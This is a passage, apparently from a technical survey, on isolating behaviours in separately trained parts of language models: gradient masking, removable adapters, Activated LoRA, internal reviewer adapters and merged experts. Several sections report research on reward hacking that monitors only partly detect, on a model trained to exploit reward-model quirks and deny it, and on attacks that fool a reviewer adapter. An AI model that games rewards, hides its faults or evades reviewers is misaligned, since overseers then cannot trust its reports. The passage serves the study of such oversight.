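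When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, the network trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without a mask. With the reserved part removed, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Shilov and colleagues call the ratio of the second number to the first "leakage", and here it was about 0.007. It stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was lower in larger models, though even the largest was far smaller than commercial systems.

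Gradient measurements partly support the absorption explanation. Without a mask, Spanish text changed the reserved part much more than English text did, relative to parameter size. But Spanish also changed the rest of the network nearly as much as English did. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of these updates matters as well as their size, but they did not measure the direction.

In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the topic. An automatic classifier labeled whole articles, so articles not labeled as biology could still contain some. The researchers converted each loss into the computing power that ordinary training would need to reach it. With the reserved part removed, the model did as well on biology as ordinary training would with 1 percent of the computing power. The figure was 62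 percent for medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and 95 percent for general topics.

Leaving only the biology articles out of training preserved more knowledge of the related sciences than masking did (93 percent), while leaving out the related articles too reduced it to 33 percent. Both alternatives left slightly more biology in the model than masking did. Restoring the biology knowledge took 350 steps of further training on biology after either masking or the broader exclusion, but only 50 steps for a model that had learned biology normally and then been trained to suppress it. This is good evidence that the parameters remaining after masking contained little biology, and that the model had not just stopped using what it knew.

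However, the reserved part did not learn its topic well. Before its removal, the strictly masked model was only as good at biology as a model trained the ordinary way with 15 percent of the computing power. When Shilov and colleagues enlarged the reserved part and let biology articles change some of the shared layers, this figure rose to 70 percent. The figure after removal also rose, from 1 to 12 percent, which means the separation was less complete.

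### When masking does damage

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found in *Memorization Sinks* that masking could harm both learning and later separation. They wanted language models to learn from repeated passages without memorising them word for word. They trained a model on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. They let the repeated stories change only one group of neurons in each MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), and the other stories change only the rest.

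Even with all its neurons running, the model was clearly worse than an ordinary model at predicting new stories. Removing the neurons for repeated stories made it worse still, and the damage grew as training continued. Ghosal and colleagues call the cause co-adaptation. They proved for a simplified two-layer network that removing the neuron reserved for a memorised example does not recover the network that training without that example would have produced. The reserved neuron's output affects the error that the other neurons learn from. Part A in the earlier example has the same problem when part B is removed.

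Several differences between the designs could explain why Shilov and colleagues got better results:

- In the experiment with repeated stories, all the neurons ran on every example, so the general neurons never had to work alone. Shilov and colleagues switched the reserved part off for some of the other material.
- Ghosal and colleagues assigned every story to one group of neurons or the other. Shilov and colleagues let most of the other material train the whole network.
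- The repeated stories were ordinary stories and could have taught the general neurons a lot about language. English stories have less to gain from Spanish ones.

No experiment varied these differences one at a time, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. The first difference is the most direct remedy for co-adaptation.

Ghosal and colleagues' alternative, memorisation sinks, controls which neurons run instead of masking gradients. About 70 percent of the MLP neurons are shared, and they run on and learn from every passage. The other 30 percent are the sinks. Each passage has an identifier that switches on the same subset of sinks every time the passage appears.

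The idea depends on the fact that many passages reinforce a general pattern, such as a rule of grammar, but not the exact wording that the network memorises from one passage. Learning from other passages tends to erase that wording from the shared neurons. The sinks for that passage are active less often, so they preserve the wording better. Because each sink is usually off, the shared neurons also have less opportunity to depend on it.

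In the experiment with children's stories, the model without its sinks predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose to about 66 percent of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, so some memorisation remained. Ghosal and colleagues also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the sinks from these models closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new passages. The method still worked well when up to 10 percent of repetitions had wrong identifiers, but much less well at 50 percent.

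Under the tests, the shared neurons don't have their own loss or an isolated update. The method still separates much of the memorised text because each sink runs on only some of the passages.

### Modules around a shared core

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) combines gradient masks with a large shared part. Each layer has a core that always runs and a small module for each specialist subject. The label on the training data selects the module, so there is no learned router.

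When a batch comes from a specialist subject, the core and the matching module both run. The module always learns from the batch, but the core learns from it with a set probability, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). When a batch contains general text, the core runs and learns, and sometimes a randomly chosen module does too, so the core trains both with and without the modules.

Roland and colleagues first tested the method on children's stories, using four story topics as the specialist topics. They express each result as the fraction of ordinary training needed to reach the same loss. Scores on the specialist topics averaged 0.95 with the matching module on and 0.77 with it off. Separate models scored 0.96 when trained with the topic and 0.78 when trained without it. The gap between on and off is small because most of what a model needs for one kind of story also appears in the others.

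A shared core was essential here. DEMix, an earlier design without one, gives every subject an expert of the same size and scored only 0.18 on the specialist topics. Each of its experts had to learn basic language from a small share of the data.

A larger experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The general data was 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The four specialist subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. Half of the specialist batches changed the core, and a randomly chosen module was active alongside the core in a fifth of the general batches.

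With these settings, each module ran on about 5 percent of the general batches, while its own subject supplied at most about 1 percent of all batches. Most of the batches a module learned from were therefore general text, so its updates were far from isolated. Yet switching the module off left the model about as weak in that subject as a model trained without the subject, and had little effect on general text. A plausible reason is that the core already handles general text well without the module, so the module has little to learn from that text.

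The modules also worked well together. Performance on virology was about the same with all four modules on as with only the virology module on, although the four had never run together during training. This nearly passes the test of preserved behaviour, except that each module's training loss also depended on the core. When Roland and colleagues instead trained LoRA adapters on a frozen core and added several together, performance generally fell. They have no clear explanation for the difference.

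In another experiment, half of the data had no labels, and unlabelled batches trained the core and all the modules. Removing the modules lowered the average score on their subjects to 0.60. The score was 0.85 for LoRA adapters and for models trained without the labelled specialist data, because both methods treated the unlabelled half as general text. Absorption would explain the modules' advantage, but Roland and colleagues have not tested it directly.

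The separation held in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with only one run at each of the two largest sizes. All these results measure how well the models predict text. It is unknown whether the separation would last through later training to follow instructions or satisfy human preferences.

### Two adapters with different training data

That later training often uses rewards, and a flawed reward can teach a model to score well without doing the task as its developers intended. A monitor that flags such answers may detect only some forms of the behaviour. If developers subtract reward from flagged answers, the model can learn the undetected forms instead. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, therefore use the monitor to choose which parameters training on an answer may change, without changing the reward.

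The GRAFT method adds two adapters of equal size, here called the main adapter and the removable adapter, to a frozen language model. Both run while the model produces its answers. Unflagged answers train both adapters, while flagged answers train only the removable one, with its gradient doubled. Some further training takes place in a different setting, called the anchor environment, with the removable adapter switched off. After training, developers discard the removable adapter.

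Ward and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, using arithmetic puzzles. The monitor detected one form of the unwanted behaviour and missed the others. With both adapters on, the model showed the detected form in up to 38 percent of its answers. Without the removable adapter, the rate for all forms together was 1.6 percent, compared with 4.7 percent before training. When Ward and colleagues trained both adapters on every answer and then removed one, the rate was about 22 percent. They averaged the GRAFT result over eight runs and the comparison over three. Subtracting reward for flagged answers eliminated the detected form, but the model then used an undetected form in about 26 percent of its answers.

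This is strong evidence that the mask affected where the detected behaviour was stored, since the version without masking had the same two adapters. The evidence about undetected forms is harder to interpret because those forms hardly appeared during GRAFT training.

A larger test used Qwen3-32B and a fixed set of recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts contained unwanted behaviour, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When a prompt asked for the behaviour, the GRAFT model never produced it on 99 test tasks, while the version without masking did so on about 80 percent. Without such a prompt, the rate was below roughly 5 percent for almost every method, and the unmasked version solved more tasks than GRAFT. Each method was trained only once, so small differences could be due to chance. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may not want a model that ignores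 an explicit instruction.

### Links through the reward baseline and Adam

Masking the gradients was not enough to keep flagged answers from affecting the main adapter, so Ward and colleagues also had to change two other steps in the training algorithm.

The reward baseline was one of them. The algorithm, GRPO, produces a group of answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, is positive for answers that training should make more likely and negative for those it should make less likely.

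Suppose a group has two flagged answers with rewards of 1 and two unflagged answers with rewards of 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so before the division the unflagged answers have advantages of 0.25 and −0.75, which sum to −0.5. The flagged answers have advantages of 0.25 each, which would bring the total to zero, but the mask prevents them from training the main adapter. That adapter therefore learns mainly what to avoid. Ward and colleagues found that this made the model less stable when only the main adapter was on.

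They solve this by averaging only the unflagged rewards. The baseline becomes 0.5, and the unflagged advantages become 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to zero. The flagged rewards still have a weaker effect on the unflagged advantages, because the standard deviation includes them. In Chang and colleagues' terms for algorithmic independence, the average and the standard deviation are both intermediate quantities that enter more than one gradient.

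The other link came from Adam, the most common optimiser for language models. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size. If a mask consistently halves a gradient, the estimate eventually halves too, and the step returns to its full size.

Suppose that, for a matching parameter in each adapter, flagged and unflagged answers both contribute 0.4 to the gradient. Without a mask, each adapter's gradient is 0.8, and Adam divides it by 0.8 to give a step of 1. Each kind of answer then accounts for a total change of 1 across the two adapters. With the mask, the main adapter's gradient is 0.4, from unflagged answers alone, and the removable adapter's is 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2, because the flagged contribution is doubled. Adam would still turn both gradients into steps of 1, so unflagged answers would account for 1.33 of the total change and flagged answers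 for 0.67. Using the monitor this way would therefore weaken the behaviour it detected, much as a penalty does.

Ward and colleagues therefore estimate the usual size from the unmasked gradient, which gives 0.8 for both adapters. The steps become 0.5 and 1.5, and each kind of answer again accounts for a total change of 1. But the flagged answers now affect the number by which Adam divides the main adapter's gradient, so they can change the size of each parameter's step, though not its direction.

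Adam also keeps a running average of past gradients, so a parameter can still move on an example for which the mask has set its gradient to zero. Like joint gradient clipping, this average affects training even when the mask works perfectly. Roland and colleagues use a separate optimiser for each part, which makes it possible to skip a part's step entirely.

### Practice without the removable adapter

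On the arithmetic puzzles, GRAFT worked about as well without the anchor environment. The main adapter alone solved 77.8 percent of the puzzles, compared with 79.2 percent with anchoring and 60.2 percent before training. The rate of unwanted behaviour was 0.4 percent, and Ward and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions.

The results were worse on six simpler tasks with a model of 135 million parameters. Without training in its final form, the model's performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six and below the starting level in a third. Unflagged answers train both adapters, so removing one can also remove some of what the model learned about the task. The drops fit the co-adaptation problem that Ghosal and colleagues found. Ward and colleagues suspect that longer training would make the anchor environment necessary for the larger model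 too.

### Why flagged answers affect unflagged behaviour

Ward and colleagues are unsure why masking the detected forms also reduces the undetected ones, which can still train the main adapter. They consider three explanations:

- The model may learn the detected forms early and earn enough reward from them that it rarely tries the others.
- The removable adapter may make all forms more likely during training. An undetected form then comes as less of a surprise, so it causes a smaller update.
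- The removable adapter may already contain features that support the behaviour, so that further examples strengthen those and the main adapter learns less. This is absorption.

The first explanation fits the arithmetic puzzles, but not the test with recorded attempts, where the model did not choose its own training data, or those simpler tasks in which undetected forms kept appearing throughout training. The second is probably incomplete, because in the test with recorded attempts GRAFT did better than a method that should produce the same effect by training the removable adapter first and then freezing it. As for absorption, exploratory measurements did not show the strong separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues reported.

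The benefit also depends on which forms the monitor detects. When Ward and colleagues swapped the detected and undetected forms in one of the simpler tasks, the final model showed the unwanted behaviour about 60 percent of the time.

The type of adapter mattered too. GRAFT's adapters are small MLPs with their own hidden units, because LoRA adapters separated the behaviour less well. Ward and colleagues think this is because two LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix *W* both add to it directly:

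*W* + Δ₁ + Δ₂

The network's output depends only on the sum Δ₁ + Δ₂. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ could each be any matrix, they would receive the same gradient on every unmasked example, and only the masked examples would make them differ. LoRA adapters have a restricted form, so their updates are not exactly the same, but Ward and colleagues expect a weaker version of the problem. Training the adapters in separate runs avoids it because no example then trains both.

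## Experiments with adapters trained separately on a frozen model

When developers train each adapter in a separate run, they start every run from the same frozen base model and let only one adapter change. For a layer with weights *W*, the output during the first adapter's run is

*h* = *Wx* + *B*₁*A*₁*x*

where *A*₁ and *B*₁ are the adapter's two thin matrices. Only these two matrices learn. A second adapter, *B*₂*A*₂, does not appear in the formula, so the first adapter's loss does not depend on it and cannot change it. Each adapter therefore has an isolated update without a gradient mask. GRAFT's two adapters, by contrast, trained together.

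An adapter only adds to what the base model calculates, so its loss has to measure the output of the two together. We can still count this as the adapter's own loss, since nothing else learns from it and no other adapter is running. But the adapter learns a correction to one particular base model. Suppose the base outputs 2 for some input and the target is 5, so the adapter learns to add 3. If the developers later retrain the base and it outputs 3, the total with the same adapter is 6. The combined output therefore depends partly on what the base learned from its own earlier objective.

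### Adapters that run at the same time

With both adapters on, the layer's output is *Wx* + *B*₁*A*₁*x* + *B*₂*A*₂*x*, but neither adapter was trained with a loss computed on that sum. Suppose the frozen layer outputs 2 for some input, and the target is 5 for the first adapter and 4 for the second. The first adapter learns to add 3 and the second learns to add 2, so together they give 2 + 3 + 2 = 7, which is above both targets. Giving each adapter half its weight produces 4.5, which is between the two targets.

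In a deep network, adapters also change each other's inputs. Suppose two layers each multiply by 1, and each layer's adapter raises its multiplier to 2. For an input of 1, either adapter alone raises the output from 1 to 2. Both together raise it to 4, rather than the 3 that adding their separate effects would give, because the second adapter receives an input that did not occur in its training.

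The adapters would not interfere within a layer if *A*₁*x* were zero for every input from the second task and *A*₂*x* were zero for every input from the first. This may be close to true, because an adapter of width 8 responds to only 8 directions in a space of perhaps 1,000 dimensions. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) makes a similar argument for a system that merges 20 adapters for each input and gives the irrelevant ones almost no weight. *LILAC* (2026) measured the overlap between adapters that were each trained to make an image generator depict one person. The average was small, at 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1, but about five times the 0.020 for random adapters.

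*LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) describes a more favourable case, in which the adapters all learned the same task but each on a different base model. When the researchers applied the sum of the adapters to each base, the base responded mainly to its own adapter. The choice of base therefore determines which adapter has the most effect, which isn't possible when the adapters share a base. Merging adapters can even bring out behaviour from the base itself. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) attributes one such effect, leaked reasoning traces, to conflicts in the model's final layers.

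Even a merge that keeps each adapter intact can fail. *MORE* (2026) gives the example of an image that should show two different subjects. If the same merged weights process every part of the image, every part receives both identities. The remedy is to use different adapters for different regions. LILAC avoids the problem by never having two adapters active at once.

### Adapters that take turns

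Language models can also use one adapter at a time, but switching between adapters is slow with ordinary LoRA. In each attention layer, a model calculates a key and a value for every token, which later tokens use to find and retrieve that token's information. The program caches these keys and values to avoid recalculating them. An ordinary LoRA adapter changes the matrices that produce them, so when the program switches to it, the model has to reprocess the whole conversation.

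Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, removed this cost. Their adapter changes the weights only from the point where the program activates it, usually with a few special tokens. If *X* holds the inputs for the tokens and Δ is the adapter's change to the weights, the keys are

*XW* before activation and *X*(*W* + Δ) afterwards,

and the same rule applies to the values and to the queries, which do the searching. Greenewald and colleagues, who work at IBM, proved that everything the model calculates before activation is identical with and without the adapter. Several adapters can therefore examine the same stored conversation, and none of them affects what another receives.

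One comparison of activated and ordinary adapters covered seven tasks and four base models. The median difference in accuracy was zero, and the mean was 0.6 percentage points in favour of ordinary LoRA, well within chance (*p* = 0.8). But single results varied widely. On Llama 3.1 8B, activation lowered the score from 86 to 35 percent on a task with Hindi sentences and raised it from 52 to 89 percent on one that involved writing questions. The small test sets probably explain much of this variation, so the average is weak evidence of whether activation will work for a particular task. Activated adapters also sometimes needed a higher rank (wider matrices). An ordinary adapter can adjust the earlier keys and values to hold what it will need, while an activated one has to use those the base model produced.

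The gain in speed is clearer. Greenewald and colleagues tested seven models with up to 14 billion parameters, in which adapters wrote short evaluations of the base model's answers. After a prompt of 250 tokens, activated adapters were 2 to 7 times as fast as ordinary ones. With the longest prompts, they were more than 20 times as fast for most models, and up to 35 times. The gain for the whole process was smaller, because the base model took just as long to write the answer with either kind of adapter.

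IBM researchers had already released a library of ordinary adapters for the company's Granite 3.2 8B model, for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Greenewald and colleagues trained activated versions on the same data:

| Adapter's function | Measure | Ordinary | Activated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a question so that it makes sense alone | Relevant passages found in the top five results | 56% | 54% |
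| Judging whether the documents can answer it | F1 score on single questions | 77.4 | 82.2 |
| Rating the certainty of an answer from 0 to 9 | Average error | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Detecting attempts to bypass safeguards | Accuracy | 94.3% | 92.5% |

A program can call these adapters in turn. If a user asks "And in Wales?", the first adapter rewrites this as a full question, a search engine finds documents, and the second adapter checks whether they contain an answer. The base model then writes the answer and the third adapter rates it. The adapters pass each other only text, which the model reprocesses with the base weights before anything else uses it.

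Such a library passes the first two tests and, by design, comes close to passing the third. In use, as in training, each adapter runs alone after the base model has processed the conversation. The library is the nearest thing so far to Drexler's services inside one model, since each adapter has a known task and its own measure of success. The adapters still depend on their base model. The certainty adapter, for example, learned to judge Granite's answers and cannot rate those of another model.

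### A reviewer inside the model it reviews

Whereas IBM's adapters assist the base model, *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) gives an adapter a role opposed to the base model's. The base model answers a user with the adapter off. The program then inserts a special token and an instruction to review the answer, and switches the adapter on. The adapter writes a review that ends in "pass" or "fail", and the program deletes the review before the conversation continues. Developers can make the adapter as suspicious as they like, because training it cannot change the model's ordinary answers.

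To create the training examples, a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote tasks with two system prompts each. One prompt was neutral and the other encouraged a fault, for instance by telling the model not to upset the writer of an essay. The model under study answered under both prompts, and Claude then wrote the reviews that the adapter should learn to produce. Claude had access to which prompt had led to each answer, unlike an outside reviewer who saw only the answer. Filtering left 28,321 examples covering 11 kinds of fault and several models.

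Dietz and colleagues tested the method on a replication of a model that Anthropic had designed for practising audits. It is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers trained to exploit invented quirks of a reward model and never to admit it. One quirk is a preference for answers that mention countries' populations in brackets. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

| Reviewer | Faulty answers | Clean answers | Average |
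|---|---|---|---|
| The audited model without an adapter | 0.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1 | 98.3 | 72.2 |
| Adapter on for the whole text | 96.6 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| Adapter on only after the answer | 78.0 | 91.5 | 84.8 |

Both adapters in the table were trained on answers from the ordinary Llama. Adapters trained on the audited model's own answers, excluding all topics related to reward exploitation, averaged 96.0 and 87.3 percent.

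The audited model's 0 percent is a weak baseline, because its training had taught it to deny everything. The ordinary Llama is a better baseline, but it wasn't trained as a reviewer, so the gap between 72.2 and 96.0 percent includes the effect of that training as well as any inside knowledge. Dietz and colleagues also trained each version only once and reported the result from the best of two to four instructions. The content of the reviews is stronger evidence of inside knowledge. Many described the invented quirks correctly, and some named the fictional study that the quirks came from, although neither the quirks nor the study appeared in the reviewer's training data. When the reviewer was given an empty conversation and asked about itself, it often listed several quirks.

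In the best version, the adapter is on while the model processes the conversation a second time, so the internal states are not exactly those that produced the answer. Turning the adapter on only after the answer, as in Activated LoRA, leaves the original states intact but lowered performance by 9 to 11 points. Dietz and colleagues suggest that an adapter that is on throughout can learn to amplify signs of bad behaviour as the model reprocesses the text.

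The reviewer also failed in several ways:

- It was very poor at noticing fabricated statistics unless its training had included them.
- Some reviews described a fault accurately and then gave a verdict of "pass".
- In 30 attempts to trick only the main model, the reviewer never failed. When an automated attacker targeted the reviewer, it succeeded after about four attempts on average. Adding a sentence about noticing such tricks protected a Qwen model through 50 attempts but did nothing for a Gemma model.

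### What the reviewer inherits

The reviewer's information about the quirks must come from the base weights, since its own training data did not contain them. Its weaknesses may also come from the base weights. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model can make up a statistic without representing it internally as false, which would leave the reviewer no internal sign of the falsehood to detect. The reviewer also receives the same conversation as the main model, including any text inserted by an attacker.

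To estimate how much the reviewer relies on inside knowledge, Dietz and colleagues swapped the system prompts of biased and unbiased answers. This lowered accuracy by 9.2 points for a Gemma reviewer trained and tested on Gemma's own answers, and by 4.5 points for one trained and tested on Qwen's answers, where it had only the text to go on. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to knowledge of the model's own reasoning. This estimate is rough because the two sets of answers differ in other ways, but it suggests that the reviewer relies about equally on surface clues and inside knowledge.

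Kutsyk and Zieliński (July 2026) used the method as a baseline in a small test in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. Their test model switches to French when a rare token appears. They gave it a reviewer trained on Dietz and colleagues' public examples and asked 100 general questions about its behaviour. An automated judge counted correct reports for 44 questions, but none of these mentioned French. With their own adapter, SAR, the judge counted 90, of which 85 mentioned French. SAR had an advantage because it was trained on the model's own fine-tuning data, while the reviewer's examples had nothing to do with French. Kutsyk and Zieliński leave a fair comparison to later work, but the result is a reason not to assume that a reviewer will report whatever its base has learned when asked general questions.

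SAR also runs two adapters at once. One holds the hidden behaviour and stays frozen, while the other is trained to describe it. The second adapter's loss is computed on the output with both running, so it is trained in combination with the first. When Kutsyk and Zieliński also trained the first adapter, the reports collapsed. The second adapter also tended to inherit the behaviour it was supposed to describe. It needed an extra loss term to stop the model from simply answering in French, and without that term the share of clear, correct reports fell from 57 to 5 percent.

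### Adapters for different rewards

Separate adapters might also reduce the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness that Tanwar and Atanasova found in reward models. Li, Du and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, with a system called HoE. They fine-tune several copies of a base model, each on a different reward. They then subtract the base model's weights from each copy and compress the difference into a LoRA adapter, which stays frozen. Each adapter therefore comes from a training run with its own loss and isolated updates.

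A user chooses how much each objective should count, and the simplest version of HoE adds up the adapters' outputs in those proportions. Li and colleagues found that this sum often works poorly for mixed preferences, so they added an extra adapter for a particular mix, which they make by merging the fine-tuned copies while suppressing conflicting changes. They also added small routers that weight the adapters differently for each input.

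The routers learn from a combined reward that emphasises whichever objective is doing worst. Unlike fixed weights, this reward can favour the balanced network in the earlier example, which had a loss of 2.5 on both tasks. In Li and colleagues' experiments, fixed weights often pushed the model towards one objective.

With five equally weighted objectives, HoE averaged 62.1, compared with 61.1 for the best alternative and 58.2 for averaging the weights of the separate models. For three objectives it trained only 8 million parameters, not counting the original fine-tuning. On two datasets that none of the models had trained on, the reward scores were:

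| Objectives | HoE, Psoups | Best of five others | HoE, HelpSteer2 | Best of five others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 3.05 | 1.48 | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| Harmless | 2.25 | 1.12 | 1.50 | 1.05 |
| Humorous | 2.03 | 0.86 | 1.96 | 1.10 |
| Helpful and harmless | 1.02 | 1.25 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Harmless and humorous | 1.79 | 0.93 | 1.58 | 1.02 |
| Humorous and helpful | 1.78 | 1.08 | 1.63 | 0.93 |
| All three | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.96 |

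HoE came first in 11 of the 14 comparisons, but it did badly on the combination of helpful and harmless. On HelpSteer2 it scored below all five alternatives and barely above the unmodified model, which scored 0.63. Some loss is unavoidable when aims conflict, but another method did better on both datasets, so part of the loss must come from the way HoE combines its adapters.

In a test with adapters trained separately on Chinese, mathematics and programming, merging them into one preserved only part of their behaviour. The mathematics adapter alone solved 66.3 percent of a set of school problems, compared with 26.2 percent for the base model. The merged adapter solved 50.4 percent, keeping about 60 percent of the original gain. Merging also lowered the Chinese score from 37.8 to 35.7 and the programming score from 16.7 to 13.7.

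### When the router chooses wrongly

An adapter that works perfectly can still do harm if it runs on the wrong input. For example, an adapter trained only for helpfulness may comply with a dangerous request, and it will do so more readily the better it has kept its trained behaviour.

Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*, argue that separately trained objectives collide because routing is poor and because each objective produces its own internal features, which interfere when the model uses them together. Their system, AlignX, has separate experts for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which are feed-forward output heads, not adapters on a frozen base. For each request, it scores the experts by the geometry of their internal features and blends their outputs according to the scores.

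The paper's most prominent result is a 171.5 percent improvement in win rate, the share of answers that a judge preferred, from 13.8 percent for an earlier system, H³Fusion, to 37.5 percent for AlignX. AlignX reached this rate after its first stage, fine-tuning with special prompts, and before adding the new routing, so the result cannot show that routing was the problem. Another earlier system, TrinityX, had an overall score of 12.12, close to the first stage's 12.28. Kashyap and colleagues also report gains over both earlier systems with the new routing, but the systems differ in more than their routers.

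Li and colleagues compared HoE with LoRAMoE, whose adapters and router are trained together, on four tasks. LoRAMoE did well on summaries and mathematics but had trouble telling dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound similar. Li and colleagues attribute this to its router, which was trained to serve all four tasks equally. HoE did better with a router trained specifically for the two tasks that involved such requests. However, its adapters were also trained separately, which may explain part of the improvement.

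## Experiments that train experts separately and then merge them

Developers can also train parts much larger than adapters in separate runs and then join them into one mixture of experts. In most of these mixtures, the experts are the feed-forward parts, or MLPs, of a language model's layers. Unlike IBM's adapters, which run one at a time, merged experts run together, and each receives inputs that other experts helped produce.

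### From DEMix to Branch-Train-MiX

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) gave every layer of a language model eight feed-forward experts, one for each source of text, such as court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. A label on each training document selects the expert, so an expert learns only from its own source. The attention layers learn from all eight sources at the same time, and this keeps changing the inputs to every expert during training.

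To add another source later, Gururangan and colleagues trained a new expert with everything else frozen, so the training could not degrade the existing experts. They also tried removing experts and measured the effect in perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Removing an expert raised the perplexity on its source from 18.2 to 28.5 on average, compared with 30.6 for models that had never trained on the source. Removal therefore undid most of the benefit of training on the source, but Gururangan and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee forgetting, because the attention layers were trained on that source too.

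In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) trained a seed model on mixed text, copied it, and trained each copy on one source. The resulting experts are whole models that share no parameters and are not trained together afterwards. The system averages their predictions, giving more weight to the experts that have predicted the text well so far. With 1.3 billion parameters per model and the same number of training updates, its average perplexity over 16 kinds of text was 14.6, compared with 15.6 for DEMix and 16.3 for a single ordinary model. An ensemble of models trained on random portions of the data had a worse perplexity of 18.9, so the gain came from specialisation and not from having more models.

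Li and colleagues also tried averaging the experts' parameters to make one model, which takes less compute to run. This worked if they weighted the average towards the relevant experts, but only after a seed phase. Without one, perplexity was in the thousands, even though all the experts had started from the same random values. Averaging predictions worked nearly as well without the seed phase on the training sources (perplexity of 13.3, against 13.0 with it), but the gap was wider on new sources (17.8 against 16.3).

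A set of whole models is awkward to train further as a unit, so Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, merged separately trained models into one network. They trained three copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. The feed-forward parts of these copies and of the original model became four experts in each layer. They averaged the attention layers and all other parameters, added new routers, and trained the whole network on all the data for another 80 billion tokens.

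The merged model scored 27.4 on mathematics, compared with 29.2 for the mathematics expert and 8.6 for Llama 2. On code, it scored 34.0, compared with 36.0 for the code expert and 16.8 for Llama 2. These results do not show how much of each expert's behaviour survived the merger, because the final stage trained the experts on mathematics and code again. Better evidence comes from a shorter experiment in which Sukhbaatar and colleagues froze the experts during the final stage. The average score was 34.7, compared with 34.6 when the experts could change. The experts had evidently learned enough on their own, and the final stage mainly trained the routers and the averaged layers.

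The routers could still leave an expert's knowledge unused. Without a load-balancing loss, they relied heavily on the mathematics expert and hardly ever used the code expert. With the loss, they used the code expert most for both mathematics and code. The score on one programming test rose from 19.5 to 27.4, but the score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 34.6 to 29.8.

Separate training improved the final scores only slightly. A mixture that started from four identical copies of Llama 2 and trained jointly throughout averaged 47.3, compared with 47.9 for Branch-Train-MiX. The jointly trained mixture also used about 9 percent more computing time. The larger benefit of separate training was speed, since the separate runs could process more than twice as much data with that much computing time.

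### How FlexOlmo makes separate experts compatible

The final stage of Branch-Train-MiX needs all the data in one place. Hospitals, publishers and companies may be willing to share an expert but not the text it learned from. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed a method for this case that needs no joint training:

1. The developers train an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public web text and give a copy to every data owner.
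2. Each owner builds a mixture with two experts, both copies of the public model's feed-forward parts. One copy stays frozen, as do the attention layers and everything else from the public model. The other copy learns from the owner's data for 50 billion tokens.
3. Each owner also trains the part of the router that scores the new expert.
4. The developers collect the new experts and their parts of the routers and place them next to the public expert in one network.

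Every new expert is trained with the same frozen public model, so it learns to work with the same attention layers and public expert. This gives the owners' experts a common basis even though they are never trained together.

The router has a list of numbers, *r*, for each expert, and the expert's score for an input *x* is the dot product *r*·*x*. An owner starts with an *r* that summarises a sample of the owner's documents, then trains it together with the expert. The public expert's *r* stays frozen because the router needs an anchor too.

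Suppose the owners could also change the public expert's *r*. For some token, the mathematics owner's router might score the mathematics expert at 2 and the public expert at 1, while the code owner's router scores the code expert at 5.5 and the public expert at 5. A merged router that compared 2 with 5.5 would choose the code expert, even though the mathematics expert has the larger lead over the public expert. If the public expert's score were 1 in both runs, the same leads would give scores of 2 and 1.5, and the merged router would choose the mathematics expert.

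No owner's training run directly compares the mathematics expert with the code expert, so Shi and colleagues add a negative number to each new expert's score. Before this reduction, the score must exceed the public expert's by a clear margin for the new expert to rank higher. Each new expert then receives mainly inputs that resemble its own training data, and the rest go to the other experts.

The owners can also pick out public documents that resemble their private ones. The developers then train the merged routers on these documents and other public text, keeping everything else frozen.

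### How well the merged model works

Shi and colleagues first merged the public expert with three others, for mathematics, code and educational text. These are some of the results, where the average covers 24 tests:

| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics expert alone | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Code expert alone | 27.5 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
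| Weighted average of parameters | 42.2 | 18.5 | 14.8 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, final stage on public data only | 40.0 | 16.8 | 6.4 |
| FlexOlmo without router training | 46.7 | 51.5 | 18.2 |
| FlexOlmo with router training | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint mixture, same compute, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint mixture, twice the compute, all the data | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

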